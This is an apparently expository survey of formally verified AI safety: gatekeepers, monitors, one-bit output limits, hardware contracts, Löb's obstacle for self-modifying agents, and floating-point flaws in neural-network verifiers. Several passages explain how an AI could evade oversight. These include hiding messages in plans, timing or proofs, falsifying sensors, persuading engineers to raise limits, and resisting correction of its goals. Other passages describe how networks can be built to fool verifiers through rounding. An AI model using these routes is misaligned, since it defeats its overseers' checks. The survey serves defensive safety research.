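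The safety proof is another induction, which shows that the module always holds a backup plan that is safe forever from the current state. Someone has to supply the first such plan, and the module then replaces it only with another safe plan. The proof holds even if both controllers are faulty. If the module runs out of time for a check, it follows the stored plan, so slow checks make the system less useful without making it less safe.

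Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards one another across a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. When the decision module was added to enforce a minimum of 1,500 feet, all three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and formed a roundabout-like pattern, which nobody had programmed. The module checked plans by running the aircraft simulator forward, so these tests show what the method can do when its model of the aircraft is right. A separate test with seven simulated robots allowed for sensor errors and disturbances, and the extra calculations took about two milliseconds.

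The design needs a state the system can safely stay in. A car can pull over and stop, and the F-16s could circle indefinitely. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) proves that every step its system carries out is permissible, whoever proposed it, but the proof assumes that a trusted component can always supply a permissible replacement for a rejected step. For an AI that manages a company or advises a government, it is much less clear what a safe replacement would be, and even doing nothing might be harmful.

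### Watching for mistakes in the model

Like Ammann's 2026 plan, Dalrymple and colleagues' framework includes monitors and a backup system in case the world model is wrong.

Suppose the tank has lost its roof, and heavy rain adds 1.5 units at each step. The pump adds 5 and the drain removes 2.5, so the level now rises by 4 per step. After three steps the level reads 72, but the model predicted between 65 and 70. Even if the sensor reads 1 unit too high, the true level is 71, so the model must be wrong. The monitor stops the pump 23 units below the limit of 95. Without the monitor, the level would have passed the limit at the ninth step.

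A monitor may also miss a mistake in the model. If the rain adds 1 unit and the drain removes 3, the level rises by 3 at each step, which is within the predicted range. The current plan is still safe, because no level in that range is above 95. But a later plan based on the same model could fail if the drain slowed to 2 units while the rain continued. Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA therefore has the monitor watch the quantities that the proof relies on. For the tank, a rain gauge could reveal the mistake while the level is still within the predicted range.

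Monitoring works best when errors build up slowly and people can still correct them. It offers little protection against a single irreversible act, such as releasing a virus. Any safety guarantee also depends on the sensors, because an AI that could falsify their readings could hide the evidence that its model was wrong.

### At most one bit

A safe plan can still carry a hidden message. If each dose for the tank is a whole number from 0 to 5, there are 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million, possible 10-step plans, and none can take the level above 91. The AI could send nearly 26 bits of information by choosing among them, and anyone watching the pump, such as an accomplice or another AI, could receive it. Hiding messages in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

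Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose a strict remedy, requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only one that meets the specification. For example, the specification could ask for the 10-step plan that adds the most water in doses of at most 5 units while keeping every possible level at or below 95. The only answer is to add 5 units at every step. The AI can either give this answer or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information.

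If the specification has a harmful answer, the AI can still supply it, but it can't add anything of its own, because the question already determines the answer.

The limit of one bit applies to each question, so an AI that answers 1,000 questions could convey 1,000 bits. If it could choose among 1,024 moments to reply, it could convey another 10 bits through its timing, so the system has to release answers on a fixed schedule. The AI could also hide information in its choice of proof, because the same answer may have many valid proofs. The verifier should therefore check the proof and destroy it before anyone reads it.

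Requiring proof that an answer is the only correct one also rules out much useful work. No essay or bridge design is uniquely correct, and even when a problem has only one solution, proving that may be much harder than finding it. A weaker rule would allow a few valid answers. If there are seven, the AI has eight options, counting silence, so its choice can convey at most three bits.

### Gates built into hardware

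A gatekeeper that checks an AI's actions can't prevent harm if somebody rewires the equipment to ignore it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build the check into the equipment. Their *provable contract* is secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it meets a formal specification. This extends the "smart contracts" used on blockchains, which are programs that carry out a transaction automatically once certain conditions hold. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a lock that opens only with the correct key and an aircraft that won't fly into a building.

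Chips that refuse to run unproved programs apply the same principle to computing. Tegmark and Omohundro's rules for changing the standards are *provable meta-contracts*, which control how people create and change other contracts. A meta-contract might require every contract to obey local law. They suggest that one at the highest level might encode basic human values, which would be far harder to specify than a voting procedure.

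A chip inside the tank's pump could accept only orders carrying the gatekeeper's digital signature. If someone opened the case, sensors would detect it and the chip would erase its secret keys, disabling the pump. Apple and Intel already sell chips with protected areas for storing keys, but Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack. They list this as an open research problem.

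Erasing the keys is safe for the tank, where the only danger is too much water, but it could be fatal in a hospital ventilator. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers might trigger the mechanism to disable equipment. They also accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so they want networks of devices that can withstand losing some of them.

Cryptography could let one party check another's actions without seeing private information. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that AI agents attach a compact cryptographic proof to selected actions. A bank could then confirm that a payment was within an agent's budget without learning the budget. The bank would still need another safeguard for actions without a proof.

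*Governable AI* (2025) describes a module that converts any command from an AI into an acceptable one, and gives a formal argument that the AI can't break the mechanism. One premise is that two different inputs never have the same hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. This is not literally true of the hash functions in ordinary use, which turn inputs of any length into codes of a fixed length, so some inputs must share a code. Cryptographers rely on the weaker assumption that nobody can find such a pair in practice. Under that assumption the mechanism may well be secure, but only against attackers with a realistic amount of computing power.

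### What the gate leaves unproved

The gatekeeper's guarantee holds whatever the AI's aims are, so its approval is no evidence that those aims are good. An AI that aims to flood the town and one that aims to supply it with water could submit the same 10-step plan, and the gatekeeper would approve both. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because people can use the AI safely without understanding its inner workings.

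But the guarantee covers only actions that go through the gate. If the AI also writes an explanation of its plan, it might use the explanation to persuade an engineer to raise the limit. It might also find an unguarded network connection or a fault in the computer it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework does not prescribe a method for containing the AI, so the AI's developers have to find and close these routes themselves.

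The gatekeeper also cannot make the AI propose anything useful. If a town depends on the AI for its water, the AI could do harm by submitting no plans at all. Adding a minimum water level to the specification and a simple backup controller would solve this problem for the tank, but the general problem is harder. Pérez-Acle shows that no system of checkable certificates can cover every program that would eventually answer each request, or every program that wouldn't. Watching a program run doesn't settle whether it will answer either, because a program that has not answered yet may still do so.

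## Proving that an agent stays safe when it changes itself

Without a gatekeeper, an agent has behavioural invariance only if every change it makes to itself preserves the limits. The agent's own goals might ensure this, since an agent that aims to keep the tank at or below 95 units has a reason not to give itself a different aim.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a theorem. Their agent can change itself in any way, because each action also selects the policy it will follow at the next step. A *utility function* scores each step from 0 to 1, and a fixed discount factor makes each step count for less than the one before. Whether the agent abandons its goals depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

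Suppose the tank's controller scores 1 for a step in which the town gets its water and the level stays within the limit, and 0 otherwise. It expects to average 0.95 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying on as before is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. The controller then discovers that it can replace its utility function with one that scores 1 whatever happens. Afterwards it would have no reason to prefer one dose to another, and by its old standard it would average perhaps 0.5 per step. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent, which value this change differently:

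| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Value of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Its present goal | The new goal | 0.95 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.45 |
| Hedonistic | The new goal | Either | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present goal | 9.5 |

The realistic agent declines, because 5.45 is less than 9.5. The hedonistic agent accepts. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident.

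The theorem concerns realistic agents. Let Q(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h, judged by the original utility function. An action has two parts, which are what the agent does in the world (w) and its policy for the next step. Let π be the original policy, and let π′ be any policy that would act less well than π after something the agent might observe next. Then

Q(h, (w, π′)) < Q(h, (w, π)).

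The inequality is strict because the agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so even one bad response lowers the expected value. An agent that maximises Q therefore never adopts π′. By induction, every policy it adopts chooses actions worth exactly as much as those the original policy would have chosen, judged by the original standard.

The theorem has three main conditions:

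- The agent's first policy maximises the realistic value exactly. An agent that only estimates these values could get a comparison wrong.
- The agent knows what each change to itself would do.
- Its utility function and its beliefs about the world depend on what happens in the world, and not on the changes themselves.

Bill Hibbard had shown only that *some* optimal agent would not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal agent makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a policy already specifies a response to every possible history.

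However, "harmless" means harmless by the original goal, which is a weaker guarantee than behavioural invariance. The controller in the example would accept a 1% chance of overflow to avoid a 3% chance of leaving the town short, and so would all its successors. They would respect a limit only if the goal penalised breaking it by more than they could gain. The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the sensor, since that changes its observations and not its goals. And if the designers got the goal wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may switch off its own learning or exploration if these would lower its expected score.

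### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows which policies are best. A more realistic agent starts with a mediocre program and has to find out which changes would improve it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better by the agent's own standard.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial software, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. It can therefore reason about its own code as it would about any other program. It changes itself as follows:

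1. The proof searcher runs many small programs called *proof techniques*. Each can write a candidate replacement for the machine's software and build up a proof, one line at a time. A new line can only be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a direct reading of the machine's own memory.
2. The machine checks whether the last line is a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the candidate at a certain time would give higher utility than carrying on.
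3. If it is, and that time has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the candidate.
4. The candidate can rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem rules out the machine getting stuck with a small improvement and missing a larger one. "Carrying on" includes continuing to search, so its utility already reflects every better rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting were the better choice, the target theorem would be false.

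Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose the initial problem solver needs a very long set-up phase, but the machine could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. Given suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

In general, though, the search may take far too long. Schmidhuber proves that it takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the best proof technique would need, but the constant is roughly one divided by that technique's initial probability. For a technique of 100 instructions, each chosen from ten equally likely possibilities, the constant is about 10<sup>100</sup>. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof that the change is worthwhile. It must also ignore every improvement that it can't prove worthwhile, however good.

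A Gödel machine is safe only if its utility function rewards safety. Designers could replace the target theorem with one stating that the new program stays within fixed limits. Schmidhuber allows a similar variation, in which the machine must prove only that a rewrite won't make things worse.

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Strictly, it needs the statements proved from them to be true, which the machine's design doesn't guarantee, because a consistent system can still prove false statements.

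### Gordon's learning operations

Gordon avoids much of the search by proving results about whole types of change in advance. The main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and passes them to the other, which takes them to the lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. In the diagram of each machine's plan, arrows show which actions lead from one state to the next. The plans must meet two requirements:

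- The second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. Gordon calls a rule that something must never happen an *invariance property*.
- Whenever the first rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. This is a *response property*.

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes the action "transmit" from its plan. Nobody needs to verify the plan again, because deleting an action or an arrow can only shrink the set of action sequences the plan allows. If every sequence in the old set met a requirement, so does every sequence that remains. Adding an arrow can introduce new sequences, so the agent has to verify the plan again.

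An agent can also move an action from one arrow to another arrow out of the same state. If the second arrow already existed, no new states become reachable, so anything that could never happen before still can't. But the agent might now loop forever, so that the required response never comes.

| Change to the plan | "This must never happen" | "This must eventually follow" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or narrow its conditions | Safe | Safe |
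| Move an action to an existing arrow, or stay put instead of moving on | Safe | Check again |
| Add an arrow or widen its conditions | Check again | Check again |

A plan with every arrow deleted would meet both requirements without achieving anything, so the agent also has to check that its plan is still useful. When a change needs checking, Gordon's algorithms re-examine only the part of the plan that the change could have affected. In one set of tests, this was up to half a billion times faster than checking the whole plan again. Speed matters because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

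Of the methods in this section, Gordon's comes closest to behavioural invariance, but it lets the agent change only its plan. The list of permitted operations, the checker and the requirements stay fixed. Gordon, rather than the agent, proved that the operations are safe, so the agent never has to decide whether to trust its own reasoning. An agent would have to decide this if it built a successor that finds proofs and acts on them.

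### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has a proof that the action is safe, in some formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule but is much better at finding proofs. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it can't predict them. If it could, it would hardly need the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the requirement to approve a successor without such predictions the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent needs a general argument:

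1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does is safe.

The agent can prove line 1 by studying the successor's code. But T can't prove line 2 for every action unless it also proves that every action is safe, even though the agent has relied on T all along.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

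If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. If T proves line 2 for every action, it proves □φ → φ when φ is "it is safe to add 5 units when the level is 95". By Löb's theorem it then proves φ, which is false. The same argument works for any other action, so an agent relying on T would be allowed to take any action.

The proof of the theorem uses three facts about provability. If T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. T can prove the general form of this fact, □φ → □□φ. T can also prove that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence S, built with Gödel's methods, that is equivalent in T to "if S is provable, then φ".

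1. If S is provable, then so is "if S is provable, then φ". It is also provable that S is provable. Putting these together, φ is provable. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. So it proves □S → φ.
3. But that is just what S states, so T proves S.
4. Therefore T proves □S and, by step 2, φ.

Limiting the length of the proofs does not remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for bounded proofs. Suppose a system proves, for all sufficiently large bounds at once, that a statement is true if it has a proof within the bound. Then the statement has such a proof whenever the bound is large enough. This can be useful for programs that cooperate only if they find a short enough proof that their opponent will cooperate. By this theorem, two copies of such a program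 cooperate if the bound is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's.

### What the obstacle does and doesn't prevent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. The successor may still be safe. If the theorems of T are true, so is line 2, and a person who accepts T can see that the successor is safe. But the agent accepts only what it can prove in T, so it rejects a safe change.

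The tank's controller can fully certify a successor with a threshold of 92 and a dose of 3, because the proof is about water and pumps and doesn't involve provability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the obstacle forbids full certification of a successor. An agent could also build a cleverer successor and keep its own old checker as a gatekeeper. Nobody would then need a proof in T that T is trustworthy, but the checker, with its original axioms, would have to stay in place forever.

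The obstacle therefore matters for an agent that has to approve its successor's *judgement*. A Gödel machine may be such an agent. If the benefit of a rewrite depends on later rewrites that the new program will approve, the machine has to show that the theorems the new program relies on to approve them will be true.

Abandoning one of the ingredients of Löb's proof would also avoid the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two that stay consistent. But an agent that reasons about programs in ordinary arithmetic already has all the ingredients. Most attempted solutions have instead weakened the trust the agent places in its successor.

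### Successors that trust a little less

The simplest solution uses a series of formal systems. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> with the extra axiom that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves about safety is true, let T<sub>2</sub> add the same axiom about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>2</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>1</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>0</sub>. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no system has to prove its own reliability.

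But each generation reasons in a weaker system than its parent, and the designers have to decide at the start how many generations to allow. An agent that starts with T<sub>1000</sub> can have a thousand generations of successors. The last one can't approve any further successor in this way, even one identical to itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *parametric polymorphism* lets every generation use the same system. It introduces a whole number κ (kappa) without specifying its value, and adds this axiom to arithmetic for every formula φ:

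If κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Each tank controller now acts only if it can prove that the level will stay within the limit for the next κ steps. Suppose the present controller wants to hand over to a successor with the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor will act only if it can prove that the next κ steps are safe. From this, the axiom lets the present controller conclude only that the first κ − 1 steps after the handover are safe. The controller can check the present step itself, which makes κ steps in all. So it approves the successor, which can approve another in the same way.

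An outside observer can confirm that this is sound. When κ is 0, the new axiom has no effect, so the theorems are true if those of arithmetic are. If the theorems are true when κ is n, then the axiom is true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems that follow from it. The theorems are therefore true for every value of κ, and the tank stays safe for any finite number of steps.

This solves a narrow problem. κ hides the series of systems but doesn't remove it. The agent can't accept its own system's theorems at full strength, and only an outsider can conclude that the tank is safe for good. The method suits requirements that designers can count down step by step. It also assumes that the agent proves its actions safe with certainty, but most agents have to act on probabilities.

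### Probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent that reasons with probabilities could be very confident in its conclusions without being certain of them. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

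The system can't know its own probabilities exactly. Consider the sentence L, "the probability of L is less than 0.5". If the system gave L a probability below 0.5 and knew this, it would know that L was true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gave L a probability of 0.5 or more and knew this, it would know that L was false and should give it a probability of 0. Christiano and colleagues solve this by letting the system know its probabilities only to within a margin of error, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The system can then give L a probability of 0.5 and be certain that the figure lies between 0.499 and 0.501, without knowing whether it is below 0.5.

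The loss of precision is a minor drawback, but no real agent could use the system because it is not computationally feasible, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method that a computer can in principle use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as it calculates. If one treats the probabilities as prices for bets, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This property also gives a logical inductor some ability to reason sensibly about its own beliefs.

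These guarantees take effect in the long run, while an agent may need to decide on a change to itself tomorrow. As Demski and colleagues note, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. At any moment, the inductor also has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any statement in that set. The inductor therefore has no probability for a full description of its own present beliefs, which makes it hard to plan for what it will do when it holds them.

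### Agents with no reason to change

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would have any reason to change, rather than what it can prove about its successor. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to alter them. The name comes from the way tiles repeat across a floor.

Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, and the proof that it tiles takes a few lines. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. But this agent makes every choice in advance and never has to trust a later decision that it can't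 predict, so the result doesn't address the problem that the Vingean principle describes.

In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It wins $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice will be red with probability q, it expects to win 5q dollars by pressing red and 10(1 − q) dollars by pressing green. Whenever q is above 2/3, it prefers red even though two greens would pay twice as much as two reds, so it would have good reason to rewrite itself.

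Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses one action at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that coordination problems don't arise and that the agent knows its own decision rule, but not what the rule will recommend. It also assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and can't trigger further modifications. Finally, it assumes that the agent's estimate of how good its best future choice will be is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

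They admit that the last assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of working notes on their proof, considers the case where the estimate may be too low by some amount. The conclusion then has the same margin of error, so a modification could look better by up to that amount. This is reassuring for a single change, but according to the notes, the error will remain an obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

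Unlike parametric polymorphism, these theorems cover agents that weigh probabilities. But they concern expected utility calculated from the agent's own beliefs, which might be wrong, and they don't prove any limit on its behaviour. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches, and say that tiling theorems need much more work before people can draw much practical advice from them.

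### Evidence in place of proof

Engineers who wanted a self-improving program that works today have mostly stopped requiring a proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a family of programs inspired by the Gödel machine. The program in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) writes software and edits its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and builds new ones from them, forming a branching tree. It can pursue many branches at once, including some that start from versions other than the current best.

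Programs of this type tend to build on the versions that score highest on tests of software engineering. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a high score does not reliably predict good descendants. Their program judges a version by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. A Gödel machine would settle whether a rewrite leads to good descendants before making it, because its target theorem takes every later rewrite into account.

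Evidence also has a weakness that better selection can't fix. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how an agent's true performance can decline while its score keeps rising on the measure it uses to approve changes to itself. This can happen whenever the measure differs from what people want, even if the agent's goals stay the same. A proof about the wrong specification would have the same weakness.

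*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that limits the risk of relying on evidence. The framework accepts a change only if a statistical test shows an improvement, and it divides a fixed total risk among all the tests it will ever run. For example, it could allow an error probability of 0.5% for the first proposed change, 0.25% for the second, 0.125% for the third, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 1% however many changes the agent considers. This answers Yudkowsky's worry that small risks add up over a thousand changes, provided that each test is valid given everything that came before it.

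The stricter tests need more evidence, but not unmanageably more. Suppose the agent compares two versions on tasks scored from 0 to 1, and accepts the new one only if it does better by at least 0.05 on average. About 4,200 independent tasks are enough for the first test, by a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality. About 14,800 are enough for the 20th, even though it allows an error probability of only about one in 100 million.

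However, the test measures only an average, and the framework guarantees only that the agent will probably never accept a change that fails to improve that average. A new controller for the tank might supply the town better on nearly every day but flood it once in 100,000 days. It would very likely pass a test on 14,800 simulated days, most likely without causing a flood. Designers could test for floods directly, but they would need about 300,000 days without one to show with 95% confidence that floods happen less than once in 100,000 days. Gordon's method would need no trial days for a change that only removed options from a verified plan.

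## What approximate computation does to a proof

Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent never harms its own goals by changing itself. Real agents are not perfectly rational, since they estimate how good their options are and round numbers in their arithmetic. Errors in the estimates can lead an agent to accept a harmful change to itself, and rounding can make a program behave differently from its verified mathematical description.

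### Small errors of judgement

Suppose the tank's controller rates each version of its own program from 0 to 1, and each rating may be wrong by up to e. It switches to a new version whenever that version gets the higher rating. The new version could be worse than the old one by up to 2e, because the controller may rate the old one e too low and the new one e too high.

For example, suppose e is 0.005. The present version is worth 0.950, but the controller rates it at 0.945. The controller rates a new version at 0.946 when it is worth only 0.941, so it adopts the new version and loses 0.009 by its own goals. If this can happen at every change, the controller may lose up to 0.01 each time. Over 100 changes it may lose up to 1, which is the whole scale, so the bound no longer rules anything out. These figures illustrate the worst case, and in practice some of the errors would probably cancel.

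The losses add up only if a program's rating changes from one version to the next. If ratings stay fixed, each switch raises the rating, so the hundredth version is rated higher than the first and can't be worse by more than 0.01. But a new version may rate programs slightly differently from its predecessor. If the version worth 0.941 rates itself at 0.936, it will accept a replacement that it rates at 0.937 but that is worth only 0.932.

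### Four imperfect agents

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out how much damage different flaws can do. They use Everitt and colleagues' model, with scores from 0 to 1 at each step and a discount factor γ, and consider four flaws:

- An *ε-optimizer* has the right goals and beliefs, but its choices may be worse than the best available by up to ε.
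- An *ε-misaligned* agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent chooses perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to events are wrong by up to ε.
- An *ε-impatient* agent chooses perfectly, but discounts the future too heavily.

Only the ε-optimizer can get steadily worse by modifying itself. By step t, it may on average have lost future value of up to

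ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>,

until the loss reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything an agent could earn.

The formula follows from discounting. At the start, the agent counts a loss of δ at step t as only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ. Its choices may lose up to ε in discounted value, so δ may be as large as ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>. The agent can therefore cause large losses in the distant future, because they hardly affect its calculations at the start.

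With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the agent could earn at most 10 in total. The possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps.

| Flaw | Largest possible loss, out of 10 | Does it grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, and 10 from step 67 | Yes |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 | No |
| Wrong probabilities | About 1.7 | No |

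The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents don't deteriorate, because each chooses perfectly by its own mistaken standards. Every later policy is as good as the first by those standards, so the original mistake never gets bigger.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. An agent might use a discount factor of 0.9 when it should use 0.99. It would then prefer seven good steps followed by nothing, which it values at 5.2, to seven bad steps followed by good ones forever, which it values at 4.8. With the correct discount factor, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. The agent loses 86 out of a possible 100, even if it never modifies itself.

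The limit on the ε-optimizer's loss also holds only on average. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent could adopt a policy that earns nothing more after an observation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Everything after the first step is worth at most 9, so this lowers the average total by at most 0.009, within the permitted 0.01. For the tank, such a policy could flood the town after one rare sensor reading.

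Tětek and colleagues study the worst case, in which an agent can change itself in any way at any time and nobody can correct it. They expect many realistic models to show similar exponential decline in the long run, but they haven't proved it.

A fixed limit can still hold despite errors of judgement. If the controller must prove that h + m ≤ 95 before each change to its threshold and largest dose, bad ratings may leave it with a version that serves the town poorly, but that version still cannot overfill the tank. This protection is lost if the check is itself an estimate. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a check that sometimes admits unsafe changes by mistake. Unsafe changes accumulate unless the probabilities of these mistakes have a finite sum, as they do in Wu and colleagues' statistical framework. The check must also keep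 accepting good changes, or the system stops improving.

### Estimating the risk instead

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) accepts that a proof of invariance may not be possible. The book includes a theorem that an ideal agent keeps its policy, but Hibbard points out that the theorem does not apply to agents that can only approximately maximise their utility. Such an agent also learns about its surroundings from limited observations, using prior probabilities that its designers had to choose somewhat arbitrarily. Hibbard concludes that it can prove only probabilistic statements about the world.

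Hibbard would therefore estimate the probability of failure and try to reduce it. In the proposed design, an agent first learns a model of the world without acting on it. Its designers let it act only once their estimates of its errors fall below a chosen threshold. Later, if the agent can't find a proof that a proposed improvement to its code is correct, it can test the new version on samples. Hibbard calls this approach less "brittle" than one based on proofs, because an agent that weighs utilities can still choose sensibly when something unexpected happens.

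This is a good argument against waiting for a proof that an agent always does the best thing. It is weaker against proving that an agent respects a limit, because such a proof does not require the agent to maximise anything. The proof for the tank's 10-step plan needed no probabilities for the drain, only a range that contained the true value. Hibbard's threshold depends on an estimate of the agent's errors, and that estimate may be wrong too. Hibbard admits that the design is complex and likely to contain mistakes.

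### Why computers get sums wrong

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so the computer rounds each result to the nearest multiple of 8.

The order of a calculation can therefore change its answer. In 32-bit floating point,

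(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1,

but

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0.

In the second line, the computer rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000, and the 1 disappears. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that added the same eight numbers in many random orders. The exact total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

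Rounding can also stop a simple counter from behaving as proved. Suppose a meter counts the water entering the tank, one unit at a time, in 32-bit floating point. In ordinary arithmetic, the count provably goes up with every unit. The real meter stops at 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next whole number and rounds it back down. If the controller used the meter to decide when to stop pumping, the tank might overflow even though the proof is correct for ordinary arithmetic.

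### Networks that passed in theory

A neural network that classifies an image may add up millions of products. Many verifiers treat this arithmetic as exact. A typical property they prove is *robustness*, meaning that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not alter the network's answer.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) tested such proofs against five standard ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. The tests used 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs with each method, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, a permitted change to the image altered the network's answer, even though the verifier had certified that no such change existed. The fastest and least precise method accounted for 32 of these failures.

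These failures are much rarer in ordinary use, because Jia and Rinard adjusted the images until the verifier could only just certify them. But any real network has such borderline images, and an adversary can look for them.

An adversary who supplies the network can exploit rounding to hide behaviour from the verifier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) gave a digit classifier a hidden behaviour that depended on rounding. The verifier reported that an attacker could cause a wrong answer on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the original network, when the true figure was 100%. They found that tiny random changes to the network's weights either disabled this behaviour or let the verifier detect it on most images. This defence works against their own attack, but they warn that other attacks are probably possible.

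A verifier that calculates exactly can still issue false certificates if the network it certifies rounds its results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a verifier that did so even though it does all its own calculations with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

Murray's results also show when this matters. For three normally trained networks, a search of the standard test images found no false certificates at the usual sizes of change. The only false certificates found were for changes of at most about two millionths, which are too small to matter. Murray then altered the networks so that rounding errors grew by a factor of about a million. The altered digit classifier was almost as accurate as before, at 98.33% compared with 98.40%. The verifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least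 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered network trained on small photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

Proofs that ignore rounding are therefore poor evidence about a network from an untrusted source, though they may be good evidence about one from a trusted source. Proof-carrying code was supposed to remove the need to trust the source. An attacker could even design a network that behaves as verified on one computer and swaps its answers on another. No verifier that checks only the exact mathematics could detect this.

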